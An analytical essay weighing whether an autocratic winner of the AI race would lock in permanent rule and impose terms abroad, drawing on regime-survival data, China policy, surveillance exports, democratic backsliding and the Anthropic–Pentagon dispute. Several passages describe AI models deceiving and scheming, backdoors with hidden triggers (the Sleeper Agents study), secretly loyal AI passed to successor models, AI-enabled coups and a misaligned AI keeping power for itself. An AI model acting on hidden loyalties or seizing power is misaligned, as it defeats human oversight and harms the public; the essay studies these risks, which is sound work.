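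Some evidence suggests that one-man control could endanger a ruling party like China's. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *How Dictatorships Work* that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-led ones. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and Svolik credits formal bodies such as the Politburo Standing Committee with reducing the suspicion among its leaders that leads to coups. If the army answered to one man, those bodies would do much less to reassure the other leaders.

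But infighting of this kind would do little for citizens. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 10 percent of successful coups and 45 percent of revolts that brought down the leader. If AI prevented revolts but not coups, dictators would still lose power, but nearly always to other dictators. The objection therefore gives much more reason to doubt that one person or faction would rule permanently than to doubt that autocracy would be permanent.

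Bad information is a more familiar weakness of dictatorships. Officials hide failures from a ruler who punishes bad news, and frightened citizens pretend to be content. AI could read the raw data and bypass the officials, so a ruler might be better informed than any before him. But Amodei lists sycophancy among the faults AI models have already shown, and a government that trains its models to repeat official doctrine may receive that doctrine as advice. Mistakes would also matter less to a ruler nobody could remove. Even without AI, Mao's government survived a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Errors are more dangerous in foreign policy, where other governments can still punish them.

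All four tools assume that AI does what its owner wants. Amodei writes that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and that developers have seen models deceive, blackmail and scheme. An engineer or a foreign intelligence service might also deliberately train a model to obey a secret instruction, which is a particular worry for a government that relies on stolen or copied foreign models. Defenders of the premise can reply that repression may need only fairly simple AI, which is easier to test and control than superintelligence, and that a ruler could use several independently built systems to check one another.

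That would help, but machine forces would still fail differently from human ones. When a human army begins to disobey, only some units refuse, and the ruler may have time to bargain. A million copies of one model share the same flaw and may all malfunction at once. AI could thus make failures rarer but much more sudden. A failure wouldn't necessarily free anyone either, since the misaligned AI might keep power for itself.

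Foreign powers removed only 16 of the 303 dictators, but they matter more if AI protects dictators from the other threats. A nuclear-armed autocracy has little to fear from a foreign army unless AI undermines nuclear deterrence, in which case an autocracy in second place might lose power to the country furthest ahead. Amodei's scenario of several autocracies, each secure at home, therefore depends on deterrence or some other balance of power lasting. Short of war, he wants democracies to let their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside. This might slow repression but not end it if the government has good AI of its own.

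### Long rule and permanent rule

Past regimes give a rough idea of how much AI would have to change to make authoritarian rule permanent. A regime with a constant 7 percent chance of ending each year lasts about 14 years on average, close to the figure Geddes and colleagues found. Foreign intervention accounted for about a twentieth of the removals Svolik counted. Suppose AI prevented all the others and so cut the yearly risk to a twentieth of 7 percent, or 0.35 percent.

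| Yearly risk of ending | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 14 years | Below 0.1 percent | Practically zero |
| 2 percent | 50 years | 13 percent | Practically zero |
| 0.35 percent | 290 years | 70 percent | 3 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 10,000 years | 99 percent | 90 percent |

The calculation is only an illustration, because Svolik's figures describe leaders rather than regimes and leave out regimes that reform themselves. But it shows that even if AI eliminated 95 percent of the danger to a regime, the regime would still probably fall within a thousand years.

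A regime that faces a constant yearly risk of ending, however small, will end eventually. Its rule can be permanent only if that risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk is 1 percent a year in the first decade and halves in each decade after that, the yearly risks add up to 20 percent over all of time, and the regime has about an 82 percent chance of never ending. A government whose AI kept improving might reduce its risk this way, particularly if everyone who remembered another way of life had died. But its rivals' AI would improve too, and each new generation of its own AI could be misaligned or sabotaged. Finnveden and colleagues describe methods meant to keep the risk falling, but no one has tried them.

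If powerful AI can be made obedient, premise 3 is well supported as a claim that AI would make authoritarian rule longer and harsher. Obedient machines would remove the refusal to obey that has ended many dictatorships, and surveillance would make the most common kind of coup harder to organise. Permanent rule would also require an orderly succession every time, goals that no later ruler wants or is able to change, AI that stays loyal through every upgrade, and no stronger power abroad. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the evidence doesn't show that it is likely.

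People living under such a regime would hardly care whether it was permanent or lasted 290 years, since either is longer than their grandchildren would live. But the difference is very important to an argument that treats authoritarian victory as the loss of humanity's whole future, because a three-century tyranny, though terrible, would leave most of that future open.

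## Would an autocratic leader impose its terms abroad?

Premise 4 holds that an autocracy able to overpower every rival would use that ability. It might not, since a dictator whom nobody can remove might be content to rule his own country. The premise is about intentions, so progress in drones or submarine tracking is not evidence for it. Such progress only helps show whether an autocracy could gain that advantage.

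### From self-restraint to conquest

An autocracy that led in AI could treat other countries in several ways, most of which fall well short of ruling the world.

| Outcome | What the leading autocracy does | Is it global lock-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | Uses its AI at home and for defence | No |
| Export of repressive tools | Sells surveillance and censorship systems to other governments | No, though several countries could each end up with a permanent dictatorship of their own |
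| Control of AI infrastructure and standards | Supplies the chips, models and rules on which other economies depend | Only if buyers cannot switch and the supplier uses their dependence to dictate their politics |
| Coercion of neighbours | Seizes Taiwan or disputed islands, or makes nearby states follow its wishes | No, as long as strong powers elsewhere stay independent |
| Conquest or dictation worldwide | Disarms every rival, then governs them or gives them orders | Yes, if nobody can reverse it |

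An outcome counts as global lock-in only if it is irreversible and reaches every country strong enough to resist. A ruler with a decisive advantage could achieve this without conquest. He could leave every foreign government in place and enforce only a ban on anyone else building powerful AI. Other countries could still hold elections and set their own taxes, but they could never again refuse him anything important. This would take much less effort than governing the world, so it may be the most likely form of global lock-in.

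Anthropic fears China could gain control of infrastructure by selling cheap AI. China could then threaten to cut its customers off, but the strength of that threat would depend on how it supplied them. A country that rents AI from a Chinese data centre could lose access overnight, whereas one that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it without Beijing's consent. It may still struggle to find out whether the developer trained censorship or hidden loyalties into the model.

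### Rulers whom nobody can restrain

Aschenbrenner's evidence for premise 4 is mostly the record of the Chinese Communist Party. Situational Awareness mentions the detention of a million Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms, the threat to take Taiwan by force and the Party's wish for a China-centric world order. China already ruled Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so only the last two examples bear directly on how it would treat people it doesn't already rule.

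Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account for his foreign policy, and that civilian insiders are more sceptical of military force than the officers who run a junta. A personalist dictator has gathered power into his own hands, so no insiders can effectively hold him to account. On this theory, a civilian party regime like China's should be among the more cautious autocracies, but it should become less cautious the more Xi Jinping rules alone.

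AI could remove much of that caution. If machines replace the generals and officials whose support a ruler needs, as premise 3 supposes, those people can no longer stop him from starting a war. He would also have fewer soldiers' deaths to justify to their families. Premise 4 is therefore more likely if premise 3 is true.

The ruler's restraint would also have to last. Even if the first ruler with a decisive advantage left other countries alone, each successor would inherit the same power. If the chance of a ruler turning to domination were 1 percent each year, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be about 40 percent.

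Some of Amodei's critics reply that he should ask whether China is aggressive toward other countries, not whether it is autocratic, because how a government treats its own citizens doesn't make it a threat to anyone else. Many governments have been one without the other. Enver Hoxha's Albania was one of the most repressive states in Europe and shut itself off from the world, while Britain and France held elections at home and conquered large parts of Africa. Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, an Australian commentary from 2026, similarly complains that debate over China too often treats authoritarian rule and a growing military as proof of hostile intent.

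The critics are right that repression at home does not imply domination abroad. But Albania could not have dominated anyone, so its isolation is weak evidence about what a dictator would do with overwhelming power. Repression can also give a government reasons to interfere abroad. A Party that cared only about its own survival might still want to silence exiles and shut down foreign AI services that evade its censors, such as the ones Amodei hopes democracies will provide. With a decisive advantage, it could order other governments to do both.

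### What China's leaders want

Some prominent people think China wants to dominate, and Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* reprints an introduction that quotes several of them. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official under Donald Trump, has written that after subjugating Taiwan, China might turn to the Philippines or Vietnam. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks Beijing has long been trying to displace the United States as world leader. Aaron Friedberg, once an adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, warns that China wants to be the dominant power in East Asia and the world's leading economy. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (Stevens, 2025) takes the view that Xi wants to recover what China lost.

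Even these writers mostly describe outcomes short of global lock-in. Colby describes regional conquest, and Doshi describes another country becoming world leader, a position that does not let the current leader simply dictate to everyone. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* says China is trying to weaken the liberal character of international institutions by writing Party principles into their documents and placing Chinese officials in leading posts. This kind of influence belongs with standards and infrastructure on the scale above, and other members can resist by voting against it.

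*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) concludes that China is a status quo power, more worried about the stability of its regime than interested in expansion. The study analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, tracking the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". It found no evidence that China wants to conquer countries it does not already claim. China's claims to Taiwan, Tibet and disputed borders go back at least to the nineteenth century, and they did not grow while its economy expanded from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

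If a fourteen-fold increase in wealth did not change China's aims, perhaps powerful AI would not either. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the study's data show only what China says it wants. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), also in *Correspondence*, add that counting how often officials mention the United States misses the euphemisms they normally use when attacking it. They also argue that even if China's goals are old, it has pursued them faster and with a greater tolerance for risk as its capabilities have grown.

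Kang and his co-authors answer that the government at least wants its own people to believe the statements, since it teaches them in primary schools. Pekingnology adds that after telling 1.4 billion people that China does not seek hegemony, leaders would be hurt politically if they visibly contradicted it. That is a fair point about present-day China, but the political damage would hardly matter to a ruler whom AI had made safe from his own people.

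Other specialists also see limited aims. *What Does China Want?* (Kuo 2025), which introduces a podcast about the study, cites three of them. Jessica Chen Weiss thinks that Beijing mainly wants a world in which its own political system is safe, and that it is not deliberately exporting autocracy. Ali Wyne calls China selectively revisionist, meaning that it wants to change some parts of the international order and keep others. Da Wei of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees neither a strong desire to replace the United States as world leader nor the ability to do it. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* takes a position in between, that Beijing's search for stability itself creates uncertainty for everyone else.

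All this evidence comes from a China that other countries could resist. Da Wei's point about capability would no longer apply to a China with a decisive advantage, and nobody can tell from the Party's speeches how it would use a power it has never had. The evidence on Taiwan is much better. Both sides of the debate agree that Beijing claims the island and reserves the option of force, so a large military lead would make an attack or an ultimatum considerably more likely. There is no comparable evidence that Beijing intends to rule distant countries.

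### Surveillance exports

Firms already export repressive tools, and researchers have measured some of the effects. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals in facial recognition and other surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of these deals, the most of any country, and American firms made 215.

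About half of China's surveillance AI deals were with mature democracies. Its bias towards autocracies and weak democracies appears only in comparison with its exports of robots, drones and other advanced goods, which it sells about equally to both groups. Relative to those goods, an autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy Chinese surveillance AI. American exports showed no such bias. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China that year. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

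The purchases may also have helped these governments survive, but the evidence for this is less clear. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI in times of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported little. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would still arise by chance about one time in nine. The heavy importers' elections also became less fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments determined to tighten control both bought cameras and weakened elections, and do not attribute the decline to the technology. Election quality also fell, though less consistently, in similar regimes that bought American surveillance AI during unrest.

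Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in which Huawei supplied technology to 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries without such projects to predict how much digital repression each recipient would have had without Huawei, then compared that with what happened. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of the gap. Ten years after a project began, the rise in shutdowns had reached about 35 percent of the gap. In democracies they found no clear effect, which they attribute to courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society.

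In Uganda, for example, Huawei agreed to supply a "safe city" system for the capital, and by 2018 the security services were using the company's technology to track the opposition politician Bobi Wine. The averages are weaker evidence than such cases because the repression scores come from expert ratings, and CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, notes that many of the contracts are secret.

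Anthropic's claim that Chinese technology has helped foreign autocrats to stifle dissent therefore has good support. But the same studies count against the idea that Beijing is imposing its system on anyone, because both describe willing buyers. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects went mainly to populous, poor countries and to those that already received Chinese aid. After accounting for other differences, they found that autocracies were no more likely to get the projects. All of these sales took place by 2021 and involved technology far less capable than powerful AI, so a democratic lead at the frontier would do little to stop more of them.

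### Dominant states of any kind

Structural realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, would expect the character of the Chinese regime to matter little. The offensive realists among them argue, in a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, that the strongest state is the safest, because no world government protects states from each other and no state can be certain of another's intentions. A state with a temporary lead in AI would have a particular reason to act on this, because a rival that caught up could threaten it later. While it was still ahead, it could use force to stop the rival from catching up.

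Defensive realists think that trying to dominate usually makes a state less safe. In The International Security Podcast's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), the Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt reviewed the modern attempts to dominate a region. France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, Germany twice, and imperial Japan all failed. Each provoked a coalition stronger than itself, and nationalism made conquered people hard to rule. Only the United States succeeded, in the Western Hemisphere. Walt said that if he were advising Xi, he would recommend expanding slowly and without throwing China's weight around, which is not what China has done in recent years.

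In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt (2025) expected a Chinese bid for hegemony in Asia to fail and thought Beijing would be unwise to try. He has since become less confident, writing in *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening* (Walt, 2026) that there had always been reasons to doubt that Chinese hegemony was a real possibility, "until now".

The defensive realists' reassurance depends on a coalition that can fight back, and a decisive advantage would by definition make such a coalition useless. Obedient machines might also make occupation easier. So if premise 2 is true, the best historical reason for restraint largely disappears. But realists think states seek security, and a state can get that by preventing others from building powerful AI or weapons that could threaten it, without governing them or converting them to its ideology. Realism therefore makes the single rule described earlier quite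 likely but gives much less reason to expect a world empire.

The same reasoning is a problem for proponents because it applies to democracies as well as dictatorships. It implies that an American president with a decisive advantage would coerce other countries too. Aschenbrenner's own plan has the United States use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", backed by military power. Those norms might be wise, but a government in Beijing or Delhi would still see them as terms imposed by another country. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) already applies that label to the United States under Trump. The more a proponent relies on structural realism to support premise 4, the weaker premise 5 becomes.

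Weeks's argument about accountability does not have this drawback, since voters, courts and legislatures can restrain a democratic leader in ways that nobody can restrain a personalist dictator. But the argument holds only if those restraints survive AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials in democracies too.

### Acting on an uncertain intention

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Party's intentions, but he argues for precaution because, he writes, if the United States and its allies lose, "we risk it all". Other countries could not wait to see what the Party would do, because by the time its intentions became clear, they would have lost the means to resist. Even if the Party's leaders had good intentions in 2026, whoever held power in 2050 might not share them.

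This is a strong reason not to rely on an autocrat's goodwill, but it doesn't make domination certain. Suppose racing would cut the chance of an autocracy gaining a decisive advantage from 5 percent to 2 percent. If an autocracy with that advantage were sure to impose its terms on the world, racing would cut the risk of domination by 3 percentage points. If there were only a one in five chance that it would, racing would cut the risk by 0.6 points. Any danger of war or loss of control that the race added would be the same in both cases, so the case for racing is much weaker if the probability of premise 4 is 20 percent than if it is close to 100.

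The precautionary argument is also limited to irreversible harms. Countries that came to depend on Chinese AI could later build or buy something else, and governments can restrict the sale of surveillance systems at any time. The conquest of Taiwan might well be permanent for its people, but it would leave the United States, Europe and India able to resist further demands. These lesser outcomes are much more likely than world domination. The obvious protections against them are a better-armed Taiwan, affordable alternatives to Chinese systems, and strong courts and independent media in the countries that buy those systems, none of which requires democracies to reach superintelligence first.

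## Would a democratic winner behave differently?

A democracy with a decisive advantage could disarm other countries, watch its own citizens and ignore its own constitution. Premise 5 holds that it would be less likely to do these things than an autocracy would. The premise combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- The winning democracy would be more likely to have a government that its people can remove.
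- It would be less likely to use AI to repress its own people.
- It would be less likely to dominate other countries, or would dominate them less harshly.

All three claims are comparisons, so premise 5 requires only that a democratic winner be better than an autocratic one. The claims about conduct at home are easy to accept on present evidence, because nobody can vote the Chinese Communist Party out and Chinese police already use AI against protesters. But the value of a democratic victory depends on how much better the democracy would be. Suppose an autocracy that came first had a 70 percent chance of ending in permanent repression at home. A democratic victory would lower that risk by 60 percentage points if the figure for a democracy were 10 percent, but by only 30 points if it were 40 percent, and the race would be equally dangerous in either case.

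The outcome in the losing country also matters, because people in China may live under authoritarian lock-in whichever country wins. In that case, a slide into AI-powered repression in the United States would add to China's lock-in rather than replace it.

### What elections, courts and a free press add

In a democracy, voters can dismiss a leader who misuses AI, judges can order him to stop, and journalists can report what he is doing without going to prison. Power is also spread among a legislature, local governments, agencies and private companies, which often want different things.

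For years, for example, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. An appeals court found it unlawful, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. By contrast, when journalists published leaked documents about the camps in Xinjiang in 2019, no Chinese court or legislature acted on them.

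Aschenbrenner's case for democracy rests on its ability to correct errors. In Situational Awareness he trusts experimentation, competition and adaptation more than any fixed set of values, because people have so often fought for beliefs that later generations gave up. A country whose citizens can criticise and replace the government has some chance of finding out that it is using superintelligence badly, while a dictator who has locked in his own plan has very little. The argument does not depend on Americans being wiser or kinder than anyone else, so a Brazilian or an Indian could accept it too.

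Voters can correct only the mistakes they hear about, and the NSA programme continued until an insider talked. If AI systems do the analysts' work, there will be fewer insiders who could talk. Voters also have less reason to correct mistakes that mainly hurt foreigners. In 1953 and 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala, whose people could not vote in American elections.

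Regular changes of leader limit a bad president to four or eight years, but they would also put between six and 13 people in control of the world's most powerful AI over half a century, and any one of them could refuse to give it up.

### How a small group could take power in a democracy

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders did not carry out orders to drag the members out, and many soldiers moved slowly on purpose. Of the 300 members, 190 got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, about two and a half hours after it began. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Obedient robots could have cleared the chamber before the vote. Democracies, like the dictatorships described earlier, depend on people who can refuse orders.

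An illegal plan is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. Suppose a plan needs the help of 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is about 82 percent. Real people influence one another, so large conspiracies stay secret more often than this suggests, but smaller ones would still be safer for the plotters.

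Amodei ranks democracies second among the threats because AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. He notes that some democracies are already losing those safeguards. He worries about having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to oversee such weapons directly.

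The most detailed account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They trace the risk to three sources.

One risk is that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever holds the office. This could happen legally, one department at a time, until nobody was left who could refuse an unlawful order.

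Another is secret loyalty. A company executive, an employee or a foreign intelligence service could train an AI to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armed forces that adopted those later models would be relying on AI with the same hidden loyalty.

The last is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have the most capable AI for months before anyone else. They could assign a huge AI workforce to planning, hacking or weapons design, while the courts, the press and the rest of the government had no comparable AI to help them notice or resist.

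Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways such a group might then take over. It could turn the armed forces' own AI against the government, build a private force, or, if its leader already held elected office, gradually dismantle the checks on that office. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with any illegal seizure of power, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

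Nobody has attempted any of this, so the account describes only what might be possible. There is some experimental evidence that models can be given hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person, kept up through years of varied work, would be much harder to train and to test for.

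Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, derive a similar danger from the proponents' own premises. If superintelligence can overpower the armed forces of any rival state, it can presumably overpower the rest of American society as well. Whoever controls it, whether one company, one project leader or part of the national security establishment, could carry out a coup with a good chance of success, so democracy would depend on their goodwill.

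Katzke and Futerman think a safe system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing one would take open debate and a lot of time, but developers in a race have to hurry and keep their work secret. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that anyone could effectively limit such a powerful technology. If no one can, even a democracy that won the race could hope for little better than an enlightened despot.

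Power abroad leads to power at home less automatically than the argument implies. The American armed forces could already defeat any domestic opponent, but they don't rule the country, partly because a coup would need the cooperation of many of their more than one million members. The danger depends on how many people control the AI and whether they answer to different bosses. The argument is therefore strong against a single secret project and weaker against several competing laboratories that outsiders inspect. But having several laboratories gives spies more targets, and no single laboratory could use the country's lead to pause for safety. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants would mean fewer sites and fewer people with access.

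### The condition of American democracy

Premise 5 is about the government that would actually hold the lead. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects, that government might already be in office.

The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, uses ratings from thousands of experts to measure how democratic countries are. Its *Democracy Report 2026* downgraded the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" for the first time in more than 50 years. An electoral democracy has free, competitive elections, but its courts, legislature and civil liberties constrain the executive less than in a liberal democracy. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year. Congress's ability to check the president weakened most, while the quality of elections held steady.

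Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, gave the United States 81 points out of 100 for 2025, down from 84 a year earlier and 94 in 2010. It still rates the country "free", and it gave China 9 points.

So the difference that premise 5 relies on was still very large in 2026. But the decline was greatest in the constraints on the president, which matter most to the premise, and it happened within a year, without powerful AI.

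These scores rely heavily on expert judgment, and experts may be influenced by the general mood. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. Their study covers the whole world up to the early 2020s, so it is a reason for caution about V-Dem's method but does not contradict V-Dem's assessment of the United States in 2025.

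### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought openly over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

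In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

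Anthropic says that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human involvement, and that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. As an example, Amodei wrote in his January essay that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. A promise to stay within the law would not rule this out.

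The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. This is also a democratic argument, since Amodei was not elected. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, argued in a brief supporting the government that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

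The Pentagon also said it feared Anthropic would tamper with its models. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that the company had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She pointed out that a few days before Hegseth declared the company a threat, he had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential.

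A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different supply chain rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

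Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials also urged the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

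The dispute supports the claim that democracies differ from autocracies. A company publicly refused a demand from the head of the armed forces, sued the government, won in one court and stayed in business. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory doing any of this.

But the company's refusal gave little protection against surveillance. Its restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Lin also held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it was about to take its classified work elsewhere. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not restore the two restrictions, because only Congress could impose such limits on every supplier. The dispute shows that the executive wanted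 no private limits beyond existing law and was willing to use emergency powers against a company that insisted on them. It does not show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans.

### What a lead is supposed to be used for

Proponents would use a lead in several ways, and some interfere with other countries much more than others. Amodei wants to supply AI to democracies under attack, such as Ukraine, and to help Taiwan defend against cyberattacks. Helping a country that asks for help imposes terms only on its attacker. Withholding chips from China limits what its government can do, but every state decides what its own companies may export.

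Trading access to benefits for concessions is harder to judge. An offer leaves the other side free if it can refuse and be no worse off. Suppose a coalition offers a poor country advanced medicine in return for a ban on dangerous AI research. The country would benefit from accepting but could refuse without losing anything. But if the coalition offers the same country AI that will make its neighbours several times richer and better armed, refusal could ruin it. Any agreement therefore becomes less voluntary as the coalition's lead becomes more decisive.

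Amodei wants a dominant coalition to limit autocracies' "AI totalitarian abuses", which would impose terms on other countries, as Aschenbrenner's enforced safety rules would. He would treat some uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. He also raises the stronger position that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He does not propose to remove autocracies by force, but a president with a decisive advantage could take that position as permission to do so.

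The domestic and global versions of the argument therefore conflict. The winner has to interfere in China to end repression there, but leave other countries largely alone to be better than an autocratic hegemon. Amodei's plan to limit abuses favours interference, while Aschenbrenner promises noninterference.

A defender can answer that what the winner demands matters as much as whether it makes demands at all. An order to stop reading everyone's messages would make Chinese citizens freer, while an order to obey Beijing would make Americans less free. Many victims of repression would welcome the first kind of order. This defence is reasonable for a narrow list of demands but gets weaker as the list grows, because the winner would write the list, judge whether others had complied and face no opponent strong enough to object.

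### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has been in a somewhat similar position before. From July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It used two of them on Japanese cities in its first month as a nuclear power, during a war that Japan had begun against it. After that, it did not attack the Soviet Union or force the Soviets to give up their own bomb project.

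In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Congress stopped nuclear cooperation with other countries, even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Europe that were not equipped to carry atomic weapons.

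General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country that was not a firm ally. In *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that ideas of preventive war were surprisingly common in the US government in the years just after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Truman's advisers formally rejected such a war in 1950, partly because they thought Americans would find it repugnant.

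The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it did not use that monopoly to rule the world. This is some evidence for premise 5, but the monopoly was far from a decisive advantage. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. American leaders held back from a war they weren't sure of winning, and nobody knows what they would have done if victory had been easy and certain.

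American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that leads in AI would have a better idea of how far behind its rival was, and might feel more pressure to act before it lost its lead.

Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from this history. He argues that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, and that a lead in superintelligence would allow a similar bargain. But the American monopoly had ended before Atoms for Peace began in 1953 and before Washington and Moscow drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. When the United States tried to establish international control while it was far ahead, it failed, so the precedent is better evidence for agreements between rivals who can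 hurt each other than for terms that a dominant power sets.

The Cold War allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of hegemon. In November 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and within days the Soviet army crushed its government. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, which they did. The United States treated Guatemala far worse than it treated France, so democracies don't always restrain themselves with weaker countries. But no eastern European member of the Soviet bloc with Soviet troops on its soil could have left as France did. If the pattern held under powerful AI, a democratic winner's allies would have good reason to prefer it to an authoritarian one, but countries outside the alliance would have less reason to.

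### Who would hold the lead

A country's orders to an AI system have to come from some person or group, and the case for premise 5 depends on who that is.

If the winner is a company, "democratic" describes only the country where it is based. Voters cannot remove its chief executive, and customers and shareholders have little reason to worry about coups. Amodei notes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to take over would be illegal or very suspicious. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. These protections depend on the government still being able to enforce its laws against the company, and a decisive advantage in AI would put that in doubt.

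If the president controls the AI, the winner has an elected leader and an army. This arrangement is the most likely to produce a usable lead, because one person can decide quickly. It also comes closest to the kind of coup that relies on AI openly loyal to the president. Whether the winner would behave differently from an autocracy would then depend on whether that president obeys the courts and leaves office on time.

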